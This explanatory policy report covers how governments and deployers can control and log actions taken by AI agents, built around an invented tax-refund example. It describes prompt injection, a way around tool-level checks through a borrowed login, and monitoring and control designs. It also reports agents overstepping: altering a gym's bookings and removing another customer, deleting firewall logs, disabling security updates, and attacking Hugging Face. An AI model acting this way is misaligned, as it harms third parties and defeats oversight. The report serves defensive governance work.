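# Governing and verifying the actions of AI agents through national policy controls

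## What does it mean to govern an action that an AI system initiates?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, to plan steps towards a goal, and carries them out through software tools. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent can send an email, change a record or order a payment, often without a person requesting that particular step. Such an action is AI-initiated, whether the agent takes it or only proposes it. Governing these actions means deciding which ones an agent may take, stopping the others, and keeping evidence good enough to show an outsider what happened. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work and answers for its use. A vendor is a company that supplies the model, the agent software, the cloud or the identity service.

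AI agents increasingly change things as well as read them. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute sorted 177,436 publicly listed agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the tools that change things grew from 27% to 65% of downloads, though agents may have rarely or never called the tools people installed. Most of this use is in software development, and most of the changes are of moderate consequence, such as edits to files. Stein identifies financial transactions as a fast-growing area where the stakes can be high.

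In this invented example, a tax authority uses an agent to process income-tax refunds. The agent proposes to pay one taxpayer 1,840 euros into a bank account whose number someone entered in the taxpayer's file three days ago. The amount is correct, but the proposal would look the same whether the taxpayer had changed banks or a thief had got into the taxpayer's online account and replaced the number. If it was a thief, the money will probably be gone before anyone complains.

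### From a goal to a payment

The model in such a system cannot pay anybody. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, is blunt about this: "The model never runs anything on its own." It produces a structured request, and other software acts on it. For the refund, the sequence would run like this:

1. The authority's software sends the model its task together with a list of tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description and the inputs that it takes.
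2. The model returns a tool call. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, a call consists of an identifier, the name of the tool (say, `pay_refund`) and an input, which here holds the taxpayer's number, the amount and the account.
3. The authority's software reads the call and runs the code behind `pay_refund`, which sends an order to the payment system.
4. The software passes the result back to the model, which either calls another tool or finishes.

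OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same loop, and its example tools include one that issues a refund for a lost order. Until step 3, the tool call is only text and no money has moved.

Nobody can read an agent's whole sequence of actions in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the model picks each step as it goes, that two runs of the same task can take different paths, and that later steps use the output of earlier ones. A sentence that an attacker has hidden in an uploaded document can therefore cause the agent to make a payment several steps later. This attack is called prompt injection.

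People can still intervene at several points. Before any call, the deployer chooses which tools to offer and how much each tool leaves the model to decide. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values their software already has, and gives the example of a refund function that takes no order number because code supplies it. A tax authority could drop the account field from `pay_refund` and have code fetch the number from the register. An injected instruction could then no longer redirect the money. This would not protect the 1,840 euros, though, because the suspicious number is already in the register.

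Intervention is most useful between steps 2 and 3, when software can check the proposal against a rule, ask a person, or refuse. After step 3, the authority can only try to recall the payment, shut the agent down and reconstruct events. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* lists human approval, automatic monitoring, shutdown and identifiers for agents, each of which applies at some point in this sequence.

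A deployer cannot always check an action before it runs. Anthropic's own servers can run web searches, web page retrieval and code execution, and the deployer's software usually receives the record only afterwards. A deployer that wants to check every payment therefore has to run the payment tool on its own systems. An agent may also have more than one way to produce the same effect. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code tool with access tokens. An agent at the tax authority that had a browser and a clerk's password could fill in the payment form as the clerk does, without triggering a check attached to `pay_refund`.

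How much an agent can do and how far it works alone are separate choices. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call these agency and autonomy, and give each five levels. Their highest level of agency is a committed write to an authoritative record, and issuing a tax refund falls roughly at this level. They argue that the two choices constrain each other, so an agent should be able to do less when a person is less available to correct its errors.

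### The model, the developer and the action

A government that wants to keep a thief from getting the 1,840 euros can regulate the model, the company that developed it, or the payment.

Developers control the model through training and testing. The main advantage of this approach is that improving one model benefits every agent that runs on it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes training Claude to recognise prompt injections and to pause when a task is ambiguous, and reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. A model with that training might well stop at a three-day-old account, but it might not, and Anthropic concedes that even its combined safeguards are "not a guarantee". The same post divides an agent into the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around it), the tools and the environment, and argues that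 a weakness in any of the other parts can undermine a well-trained model. This seems right, although Anthropic sells the model and has an interest in spreading responsibility.

Agents are also difficult to test. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) argue in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that many existing evaluation practices suit agents badly, because agents act over time and respond to users and surroundings. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. The first attempt lost money. With newer models and better oversight tools, the agent did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but the same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation 5. This is an anecdote about one shop, but it illustrates that a good result in one place may be a poor guide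 to results in another. Training also cannot supply missing facts, so a model cannot consider the date of the account change if that date is not in the material it receives.

Law can also regulate models and systems, as the European Union's AI Act does. Gardhouse and colleagues think that agents fit the Act poorly. It classifies systems largely by intended use and general-purpose models largely by the computing power used to train them, but an agent's risk depends on the tools and permissions that somebody gives it later. For example, when the tax authority adds `pay_refund`, it changes the agent's risk without changing the computing power used to train the model.

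California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act put heavier duties on certain kinds of developers. Such duties can cover careless practice at a large company without requiring each product to be classified anew, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that a capable agent from a smaller firm may escape them.

A second problem is that a developer may not be able to see what happens after its model requests an action. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 tool calls from the company's public interface. About 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, seemed irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. Anthropic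 also could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed a call. The developer would likewise not know the outcome of the tax refund request.

Controlling the action means requiring permission at the moment it would take effect. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) takes this idea from older institutions. A physician can reason unsupervised, but a prescription for a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source. In the paper's design, the agent plans freely but cannot execute high-risk actions on its own authority. The check works the same way whether a bad proposal comes from a mistake, an injected instruction or a badly trained model. It can also use facts that the agent never saw. A deployer can set up the check alone. The tax authority,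 for example, does not train the model but decides what its payment system accepts.

The evidence that this works is thin so far. Salfeld-Nebgen offers a proof of concept and two worked examples, but no measurements. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) reports tests of a prototype on 10,000 simulated cloud infrastructure operations, 2,500 of them unsafe. Written rules stopped 2,325 of the unsafe operations, and a second check, which compares the agent's stated reason with the real condition of the system, stopped the remaining 175. However, by the paper's description, every unsafe proposal either broke a rule or contradicted the system's own readings. The result therefore doesn't show that the prototype would stop an action like the refund, which does neither unless the tax authority has written a rule about new accounts.

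Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the check has other limits. It covers only the actions that an organisation has designated, and it enforces a rule even if the rule is bad. Facts can change between the check and the payment. An agent can also break a harmful plan into steps that are each legitimate. Stein's work suggests another gap, because an agent with no tools for acting can still deceive its user, and then there is no action to stop. Training and duties on developers therefore still matter even where every payment is checked.

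### The basic tools

The parts from which engineers build such a check are mostly older than AI agents.

A credential is a secret or a signed token that a system accepts as proof that the holder may have access. A payment system makes a payment when it receives the right credential, so anyone who holds that credential can pay. Revoking a credential means withdrawing it before it expires.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. An attestation is a signed statement by an identified source that something is true. For instance, the taxpayer register could attest that the account number changed three days ago. The signature confirms the source of the statement but not its truth. If a thief entered the new number,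 the register's signature on it would still be valid.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from any piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one digit, such as 1,840 to 1,940, gives a completely different one. So two parties can confirm that they hold the same document by comparing a few dozen characters.

A policy engine is software that applies written rules to a request and returns allow or deny. Given the same facts, it always returns the same answer, which a language model is not guaranteed to do. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example for releasing software, the engine denies anything its rule does not allow, and the rule allows a release only if the automated tests passed, at least two reviewers approved and a scan found no serious vulnerabilities.

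The gateway, which some papers call a broker, hub or proxy, is the only component that holds the credentials for an action, and it carries out the action only after the check. He and Yu state that their guarantees hold only if every change passes through the controlled route, and a password accidentally left where the agent can reach it is enough to break that condition.

Finally, each log entry in He and Yu's version contains the proposal, the agent's justification, the decision, the action, a hash of the facts behind the decision and a hash of the previous entry. If someone edits an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. This makes the log tamper-evident: entries can still be altered, but the change is detectable if somebody outside has kept a copy of a later hash. Without that copy, a person who controls the whole log could recompute the hashes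 from the altered entry onwards.

### Four questions

Any control over AI-initiated actions has to identify who is acting, define what they may do, block everything else, and provide proof afterwards of what happened.

The first is difficult because an agent often works under a person's login. If the refund agent uses a clerk's account, the payment system's records will show the clerk's name. On the second, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) makes a useful distinction between access to data and the right to act on it. The refund agent must read the taxpayer's file to do its work, but permission to read the file does not determine whether the agent may send money to the account listed there.

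The third question distinguishes having a rule from enforcing it. Many agents' guardrails are instructions to the agent, such as "Do not pay refunds to recently changed accounts". An agent that overlooks this instruction will make the payment, unless the credential is held by a gateway that enforces the rule. The fourth question concerns people who were not present when the agent acted, such as an auditor, a court, or the taxpayer whose 1,840 euros went missing.

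*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes shared technical systems with three functions: attributing actions to agents and their users, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, includes the same three functions and adds that regulators or courts should be able to inspect tamper-evident logs after an incident. "Shaping" covers both the rule and whatever enforces it, but it helps to distinguish the two because an organisation can easily have a careful written policy and no component that applies it.

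### Two meanings of national control

A state may want to govern only the AI agents that its own agencies use, or everyone's. It has the powers of a deployer over its own agencies, so it can decide where credentials are kept, require every ministry to use one gateway, and refuse payments that arrive by another route. The United Arab Emirates' control tower for government agents is an example of a state governing its own agencies' agents.

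A state can govern everyone else's agents through law, including those of foreign providers. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the AI Act binds providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and covers systems whose outputs people use inside the EU. Authorities can fine a provider, order a product off the market and in some circumstances ask third parties to cut off access to it. None of these powers works fast enough to stop a single payment. States can also monitor what agents are becoming able to do. Stein's tracking of payment tools, part of a trial with the UK government's financial authorities, gave them an early view of what agents might soon be able to do with money, but no means of stopping a given transfer.

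The two meanings overlap when private agents use public services, as in the incident at Australia's Medicare portal. The refund case may be another example, because whoever changed the account number three days ago may have used an agent that the tax authority neither deployed nor approved. The authority cannot control that agent's model, developer or instructions, but the change went through the authority's own portal, where it can set the conditions.

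## What do governments already require of organisations that deploy AI agents?

As of October 2026, governments have published a good deal about AI agents but have put few binding duties on the organisations that deploy them. The most demanding rules are in the European Union's AI Act, but its most relevant articles do not apply until December 2027. The most detailed advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a set of non-binding recommendations that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

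Singapore launched a model framework for AI agents in January 2026. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). In February, the US standards agency NIST started a programme to produce "voluntary guidelines" (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). In May, China's internet regulator, planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued a policy document on agents, the Implementation Opinions (unofficial translation in Geopolitechs, *China's first policy framework for AI agents*).

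| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Does it bind? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Yes | Applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Six-agency guidance | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry | No | Published 1 May 2026 |
| US AI Agent Standards Initiative | Industry, researchers and standards bodies | No | Started February 2026 |
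| Singapore's model framework | Every organisation deploying agents in Singapore | No | Launched 22 January 2026 |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Mainly regulators, also developers and platforms | Sets policy; duties depend on the measures regulators adopt | Issued 8 May 2026 |

General law applies alongside these requirements. A deployer whose agent leaks personal data or breaks a contract may be held responsible even where no rule mentions agents.

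### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, so how it treats an agent depends on what the agent is used for. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. The Act distinguishes deployers from providers, which develop a system and put it on the market.

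Four articles deal with oversight and records:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to spot risks and to monitor how the system operates.
- Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, resist the habit of trusting its output too readily, override or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.
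- Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.
- Article 26 covers deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the duties: follow the instructions for use, provide competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. Public authorities must also register their use of the system.

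Organisations may find it harder to prove compliance than to write compliant policies. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. A deployer should be able to name the reviewer, say what that person may decide and what triggers an intervention, and show a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The IAPP adds that many mid-sized companies have a record-keeping policy but often cannot show that it covers the AI system in question.

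These duties were due to begin for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It took effect on 27 July and delayed the Annex III duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of *Article 26*.

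The agent paying the 1,840-euro refund would probably fall outside these articles even then. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential public assistance benefits, but a refund of overpaid tax doesn't look like such a benefit. Recital 59 of the Act says that systems for the administrative proceedings of tax authorities should not count as law enforcement systems. An agent that decides on housing benefit would very likely be high-risk. If both agents sent the same amount to the same wrong account, Article 26 would require only the benefit agent's deployer to keep the log.

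### Identity and permission

The AI Act regulates AI systems, while the six agencies and the Chinese regulators also consider individual decisions and requests.

| Control | EU AI Act | Six-agency guidance | China's Implementation Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Registration of many high-risk systems, but no identity for each agent | Separate keys or certificates for each agent, and a registry | Explore platforms that register agents and manage their identities |
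| Permission | Use that follows the provider's instructions | Minimum access, with a check at every request | Define which decisions the user must make, which need authorisation and which the agent may make |
| Human oversight | Competent people who can override the system | Prior approval for high-impact actions | The user keeps the final decision |
| Logs | Automatic, kept for at least six months | Comprehensive, with no write access for agents | Explore traceable records of behaviour in key uses |
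| Shutdown | A stop button or similar procedure | Interruption during a task, safe defaults and rollback | Tools to block agents and recover; recalls in sensitive sectors |

The six agencies use a hypothetical procurement agent to explain why identity and permission belong together. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews this access only once, at launch. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices for a while, because in the logs this looks like a trusted agent doing its usual work. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with more rights to act for them.

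The guidance calls this a privilege risk and names four other classes. Design and configuration risks come from the way an organisation sets the system up. For example, if software checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a permission that is no longer justified. Behaviour risks include an agent turning off security updates because its task is to keep a server running without interruption. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and suppliers, through which one error can spread. Accountability risks come from the difficulty of finding out which agent or design choice caused an outcome.

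The agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates, to reduce privilege risks. The organisation should keep a registry of approved agents, periodically compare it with the agents running, and refuse access to any agent or key not on it. It should replace permanent passwords with credentials that expire when the job is done. For high-impact actions, the agent should receive a credential only when it needs one. A central component should then verify identity and authorisation for each request, and the agent should supply a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. No agent should be able to change its own privileges. If an agent delegates work, the delegation should require approval, or at least have an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

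In the refund case, this would prevent the agent from paying from a clerk's account and make old credentials useless to a thief. It would not protect the 1,840 euros, because the tax authority would still have to write its own rule about recently changed account numbers.

Under China's Implementation Opinions, regulators and industry are to define which decisions only the user may take, which the agent may take with the user's authorisation, and which it may take alone. The agent must not exceed its authorisation, and the user keeps the right to know and the final say. These categories are useful, but the document does not assign actions to them. Geopolitechs points out that it leaves open whether an agent may make payments, delete files or submit government forms. The document is even more tentative about identity, and proposes exploring platforms where developers could register agents and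 declare what the agents can do.

The American programme's work on agent authentication and identity is also at an early stage. NIST lists this research among its activities and invited comments on a concept paper about it until 2 April 2026. Two other consultations closed in March. It is unclear what the programme has issued since.

Singapore's framework has four dimensions, which the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists as assessing and bounding risks upfront, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls and processes, and enabling end users to act responsibly. The first dimension covers permission. The framework applies equally to organisations that buy their agents and those that build them.

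### Oversight, logs and shutdown

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person can intervene, but it does not in general require approval before the system acts. It does require two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. The six agencies go further and recommend that agents get human approval before any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also want designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, which is sensible because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether to ask about it.

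The agencies suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by several agents and a human for actions with high stakes. The multi-agent part looks weaker than the rest, because two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, and two agents that read the same poisoned document may both follow it. The agencies warn elsewhere in the guidance that a compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms". A second agent may catch some errors, but the organisation should not count it as an independent reviewer unless it has a different source of information.

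A stop button of the kind in Article 14 prevents an agent's next action but does not undo what it has already done. The agencies likewise recommend a way to interrupt an agent during a task. They also recommend automatically cutting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, having it stop and refer the matter to a person by default when it is uncertain, and providing ways to roll back its changes.

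An Australian case shows why rollback matters. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the agent could not reverse the removal. A stop button would not have saved the customer's place, because it was lost before anyone could have pressed the button.

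The agencies give another hypothetical example, this one about logs. An update agent has permission to write anywhere on a company's devices, and a malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting evidence. The agencies therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. They also recommend that operators compare reports from several independent monitoring systems, and record tool calls and changes in identity and privileges.

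The agencies acknowledge that agent logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes important entries hard to find. They recommend storage-efficient methods but do not specify how long to keep the records. The AI Act sets a retention period, but Article 12 does not require logs that reveal tampering.

Six months may also be too short for some harms. A taxpayer whose refund went to a thief in April might notice only when preparing the next year's return, and by then a deployer that kept its logs for the minimum period would have deleted them. Article 26(6), as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of at least six months, so a careful deployer of a high-risk system would keep its logs longer.

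No one knows how much protection all this gives. The scenarios in the six-agency guidance are illustrations, and the document reports no tests of its recommendations. The agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". Perhaps for this reason, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice would rule out the refund agent, because it reads tax files and sends money. Yet many pages of the guidance explain how to handle privileged agents and high-impact actions. Most plausibly, the agencies expect organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks and want them to do so less dangerously.

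### Rules for a fixed purpose

The AI Act ties many of its duties to a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This works well for software that scores loan applications, because the provider knows at the time of sale what the output will be and roughly who will read it, and can design the oversight and logs around that. With a general-purpose agent, the tools the deployer connects and the steps the model selects determine much of this after the sale.

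Suppose a company gives its managers a general office agent, and one manager asks it to clear her inbox. The inbox contains eleven job applications, which the agent sorts before sending eight rejections. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use, but the provider did not sell the agent for recruitment, the company did not deploy it for that purpose, and the manager did not mention it. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The Act's wording doesn't settle whether anyone here changed the purpose. It is doubtful that anyone did, but a regulator might argue that the company did so in effect by letting the agent both read applications and send email.

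Article 14, on oversight, raises a related difficulty because it describes a person who can disregard, override or reverse the system's output. This is easy with a loan score, because nothing happens until someone uses it. But the eight applicants have already read the rejections the agent sent. A person can write to them again to repair the mistake, but it is too late to override the output. The article says that oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that an agent like this needs approval before it sends anything. However, the text doesn't mention this step, so the deployer has to infer it.

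The duty to keep logs also suits a more self-contained system than an agent, whose records may be spread across several organisations. It covers only logs that the AI system generates and that are under the deployer's control. For a refund, the vendor might hold the record of the model's reasoning, the tax authority the record of the tool call, and a bank the record of whether the money left. The authority could keep every log the article requires and still be unable to show what happened to the 1,840 euros.

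The Act's approach is still useful for agents. Rules based on use do not need rewriting whenever the technology changes, and having to state a purpose gives a deployer a reason to build a narrower agent. A bank's agent that only assesses credit, with a short list of tools, fits the Act about as well as ordinary scoring software does. The office agent would also fit better if it could draft messages to outsiders but not send them. So Gardhouse and colleagues' view that agents fit the Act poorly applies most strongly to general-purpose agents with wide access. A check on every request, as in the six-agency guidance, suits those agents much better, but following the guidance is voluntary.

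### Voluntary standards and binding rules

The argument for voluntary standards is based on the immaturity of the field. If the people who write security guidance cannot yet reliably validate the security of agents, a law that prescribes today's methods may require the wrong ones for years. The EU's experience partly supports this argument. The European Commission proposed the delay to the high-risk rules largely because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. A binding duty to provide "effective" oversight gives deployers little guidance until someone has worked out what effective oversight involves.

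Agents also work across borders and platforms, so Geopolitechs argues that domestic law alone cannot govern them and that shared protocols may matter more than rules for individual applications. NIST also emphasises industry-led standards and open protocols, so that agents from different companies can work together. The purpose of NIST's programme is partly commercial, since its stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

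The argument for binding rules is that the people who bear the harm often have no influence over the controls. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list did not choose the agent, and neither its user nor its vendor had much reason to spend money on protecting that customer. A deployer that expects to be at fault also has an interest in keeping poor logs, so a voluntary duty to keep records is likely to fail in the cases where an outsider most needs them. This argument can't be blamed for the delay in the EU, because a simple duty to keep payment records for several years would not have to wait for better methods of testing agents.

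Voluntary standards can gain practical force without a new law. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects that the American standards may influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions, and it advises financial institutions to help shape the standards early. Guidance also spreads between authorities. In July 2026 the secretariat of mainland China's cyber security standards committee published a practice guide on deploying agents safely, and by August Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the PCPD (2026), had adapted it into a checklist. The checklist is for general reference only, and its items are modest, such as getting installation files from official channels and checking that nobody has altered them.

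China's Opinions combine the two approaches. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the document relies on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-discipline. It also supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. But the same regulators are under pressure to promote agents, which may make them hesitate to order many recalls. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) refers to a government target of over 70% adoption for agents and similar applications by 2027.

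Regulators have had little chance to enforce the agent-specific provisions. No authority can fine a deployer for breaching Article 26 until the article applies. Fines can then reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined, so a tax authority might face no fine even if its agent were high-risk. The other instruments, apart from China's, have no penalties of their own. In the gym case, the Australian agency responded with a public notice that linked the incident to the risks in its guidance. Any penalty before December 2027 would have to come from other law, such as data protection or consumer law, or from measures that Chinese regulators adopt under the Opinions.

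The National Law Review cautions organisations against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the new law also adds prohibited practices and expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisor. The new bans on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material begin on 2 December 2026. They restrict what a system may produce but do little to determine whether an agent may take an action such as sending a payment.

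Binding rules seem easier to justify for records and for actions that hurt third parties, and voluntary standards for technical methods that are still changing. Without waiting for either, a government can apply the six-agency recommendations to its own agencies by making them conditions of purchase or instructions to ministries. China has already issued ground rules for government offices that use AI models. The rules urge lower-level governments to use the same systems as the levels above them but do not specify how to choose a model, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated them.

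## How can a system tell which agent is acting, and for whom?

Suppose the tax authority runs its refund agent under the login of a clerk who has access to the taxpayer register and the payment system. At 14:05 the agent sends 1,840 euros to the account number someone entered three days earlier. When the taxpayer complains, an investigator opens the payment system's log and finds the time, the amount, the account and the clerk's name.

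The investigator cannot tell from this log who decided to pay. The clerk may have ordered the payment herself, asked the agent to pay this particular refund, or told it to clear the queue and left it unattended. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi firm explores security concerns* (2026) adds that such a log may not show whether another tool was involved. The clerk can therefore blame the agent for a payment she made, or her employer can blame her for one she never saw. The log lacks what security engineers call non-repudiation, which means evidence good enough that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it later.

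A borrowed account also weakens control before anything goes wrong. The payment system cannot set a lower limit for the agent than for the clerk, because both appear as the same user. The agent can use all of the clerk's access, including access unrelated to refunds. To stop the agent, the authority has to change the clerk's password or lock her out too.

In the post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, object to shared credentials "in all contexts". They write that agents should be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the person or system that operates them. The post, which Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* dates to 27 August 2026, is advice, not a formal guideline. It also covers agents that people run on their own computers under their local user accounts.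 Such an agent can impersonate its user even if nobody has typed a password into it.

Private users also let agents act under their identities. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* mentions a member of Estonia's e-Residency programme, which gives foreigners a digital identity, who uses Claude to deal with the tax board and manage bank accounts. He only occasionally enters codes in Smart-ID, an app for proving who he is. The tax board probably assumes he is doing the paperwork himself.

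### Giving the agent its own identity

The alternative is a scoped identity, which belongs to the agent itself, names a responsible person or body, and limits what the agent may access and for how long. Such an identity needs more than a name. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the code repository Hugging Face without authorisation. ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* reports that the agent that set up a forum for the others called itself PHASEONE10841, but any other program could have used that name. Engineers therefore separate identification (which agent this claims to be) from authentication (proof of the claim) and authorisation (what the agent may do).

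For the refund agent, the procedure could run like this, with invented figures:

1. The tax authority enters the agent in an internal register as `refund-agent-07`, with its purpose, its software version and an owner, in this case the head of the refunds unit.
2. When the agent starts, an identity service checks that the expected program is running on the expected server. It then issues a credential that expires after ten minutes. The credential names a public key, and only the agent holds the matching private key.
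3. The credential also states its limits. Only the payment system may accept it, only for refunds, and only up to 5,000 euros each. If the agent presents it to the email server, the server rejects it.
4. Shortly before the ten minutes are over, the agent requests a new credential. The identity service repeats its checks and looks up whether the agent is still in the register and still has an owner. If the head of the unit has left and nobody has taken over, the service refuses.
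5. To revoke the identity, the owner or the security team marks it as withdrawn. The clerk's account continues to work.

The short lifetime matters because many systems check only a credential's signature and expiry time. If the security team withdraws the agent at 14:02 and its current credential runs until 14:10, a payment system that checks only these will keep accepting the agent's orders for eight minutes, or 480 payments at one per second. The payment system can prevent this by checking every order with the identity service, but then no refunds go out when the identity service is down.

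Many deployers use a permanent key instead, because it is the fastest way to get an agent working. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that such a key doesn't prove identity, since anyone who obtains it can use it. They add that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) makes the sender prove that it holds the private key, as in step 2, so a thief who copies only the credential cannot use it.

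The weak point in this procedure may be the owner. A commentator in Enterprise Security Tech wants a person to approve what each agent can do, which systems it can access and what risks it may take. This is reasonable for five agents, but Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, cite estimates that machine identities in organisations outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. The figure includes service accounts, tokens and automated workflows as well as AI agents. A manager responsible for several hundred of these identities may not actually oversee them.

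Kurtz and Krawiecka propose a machine identity taxonomy that lists 37 kinds of risk and divides the work of managing them into six domains: the life cycle of identities, cryptographic authentication, access that changes with the task, accountability, the supply chain, and differences between jurisdictions. Issuing a credential is only one part of this work. The framework is still a proposal, however, and some of its supporting evidence is weak. Kurtz and Krawiecka attribute the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which they say cost between $5.4 and $10 billion, to an "ungoverned automated agent". The cause was a faulty update from a legitimate supplier, which would have had a valid identity under any scheme.

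### What the existing standards contribute

Most of this procedure can use standards that predate AI agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), list several candidates. Three of them do different parts of the job:

- SPIFFE gives cryptographic identities to workloads, meaning running programs. It can show the payment system that the caller is the refund agent and not some other program on the network.
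- OpenID Connect provides evidence about a login. With it, the authority's software can confirm that the head of refunds signed in this morning before she authorised the agent.
- OAuth issues access tokens, which let a program use a service for someone without having that person's password. The refund agent would present an OAuth token when it orders a payment.

An organisation needs some combination of these. SPIFFE alone would identify the program calling the payment system, but not whom it is acting for. If the system relied only on a basic OAuth token, the token would show that permission had been granted, but not whether the caller had stolen it.

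Booth and colleagues also list SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across many systems. If the refund agent has accounts in ten systems, SCIM can help the authority remove them all when it retires the agent. Booth and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, already relies on OAuth.

OAuth fits agents imperfectly. IDMWORKS, an identity-systems company, explains that OAuth's designers had in mind a person who lets one application act for them. An agent has to carry authority for a specific task through a series of systems. Older tokens also describe permissions broadly, such as a right to "make payments". A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can specify details such as an amount or a recipient, so it comes close to expressing what a full mandate contains.

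SpruceID (2026), which sells identity software, suggested in its comments to NIST that deployers attach identity and capabilities to the environment an agent runs in, along with its storage and network access. The limits then stay in place whatever the model produces.

### Passing authority from one agent to another

An agent can hand part of its work to another agent, possibly one from a different company. Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol, released in April 2025, supports this by having each agent publish a card that lists its capabilities and how others must authenticate to it. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that agents in such chains rarely verify each other cryptographically and that organisations rarely state who is accountable for the result.

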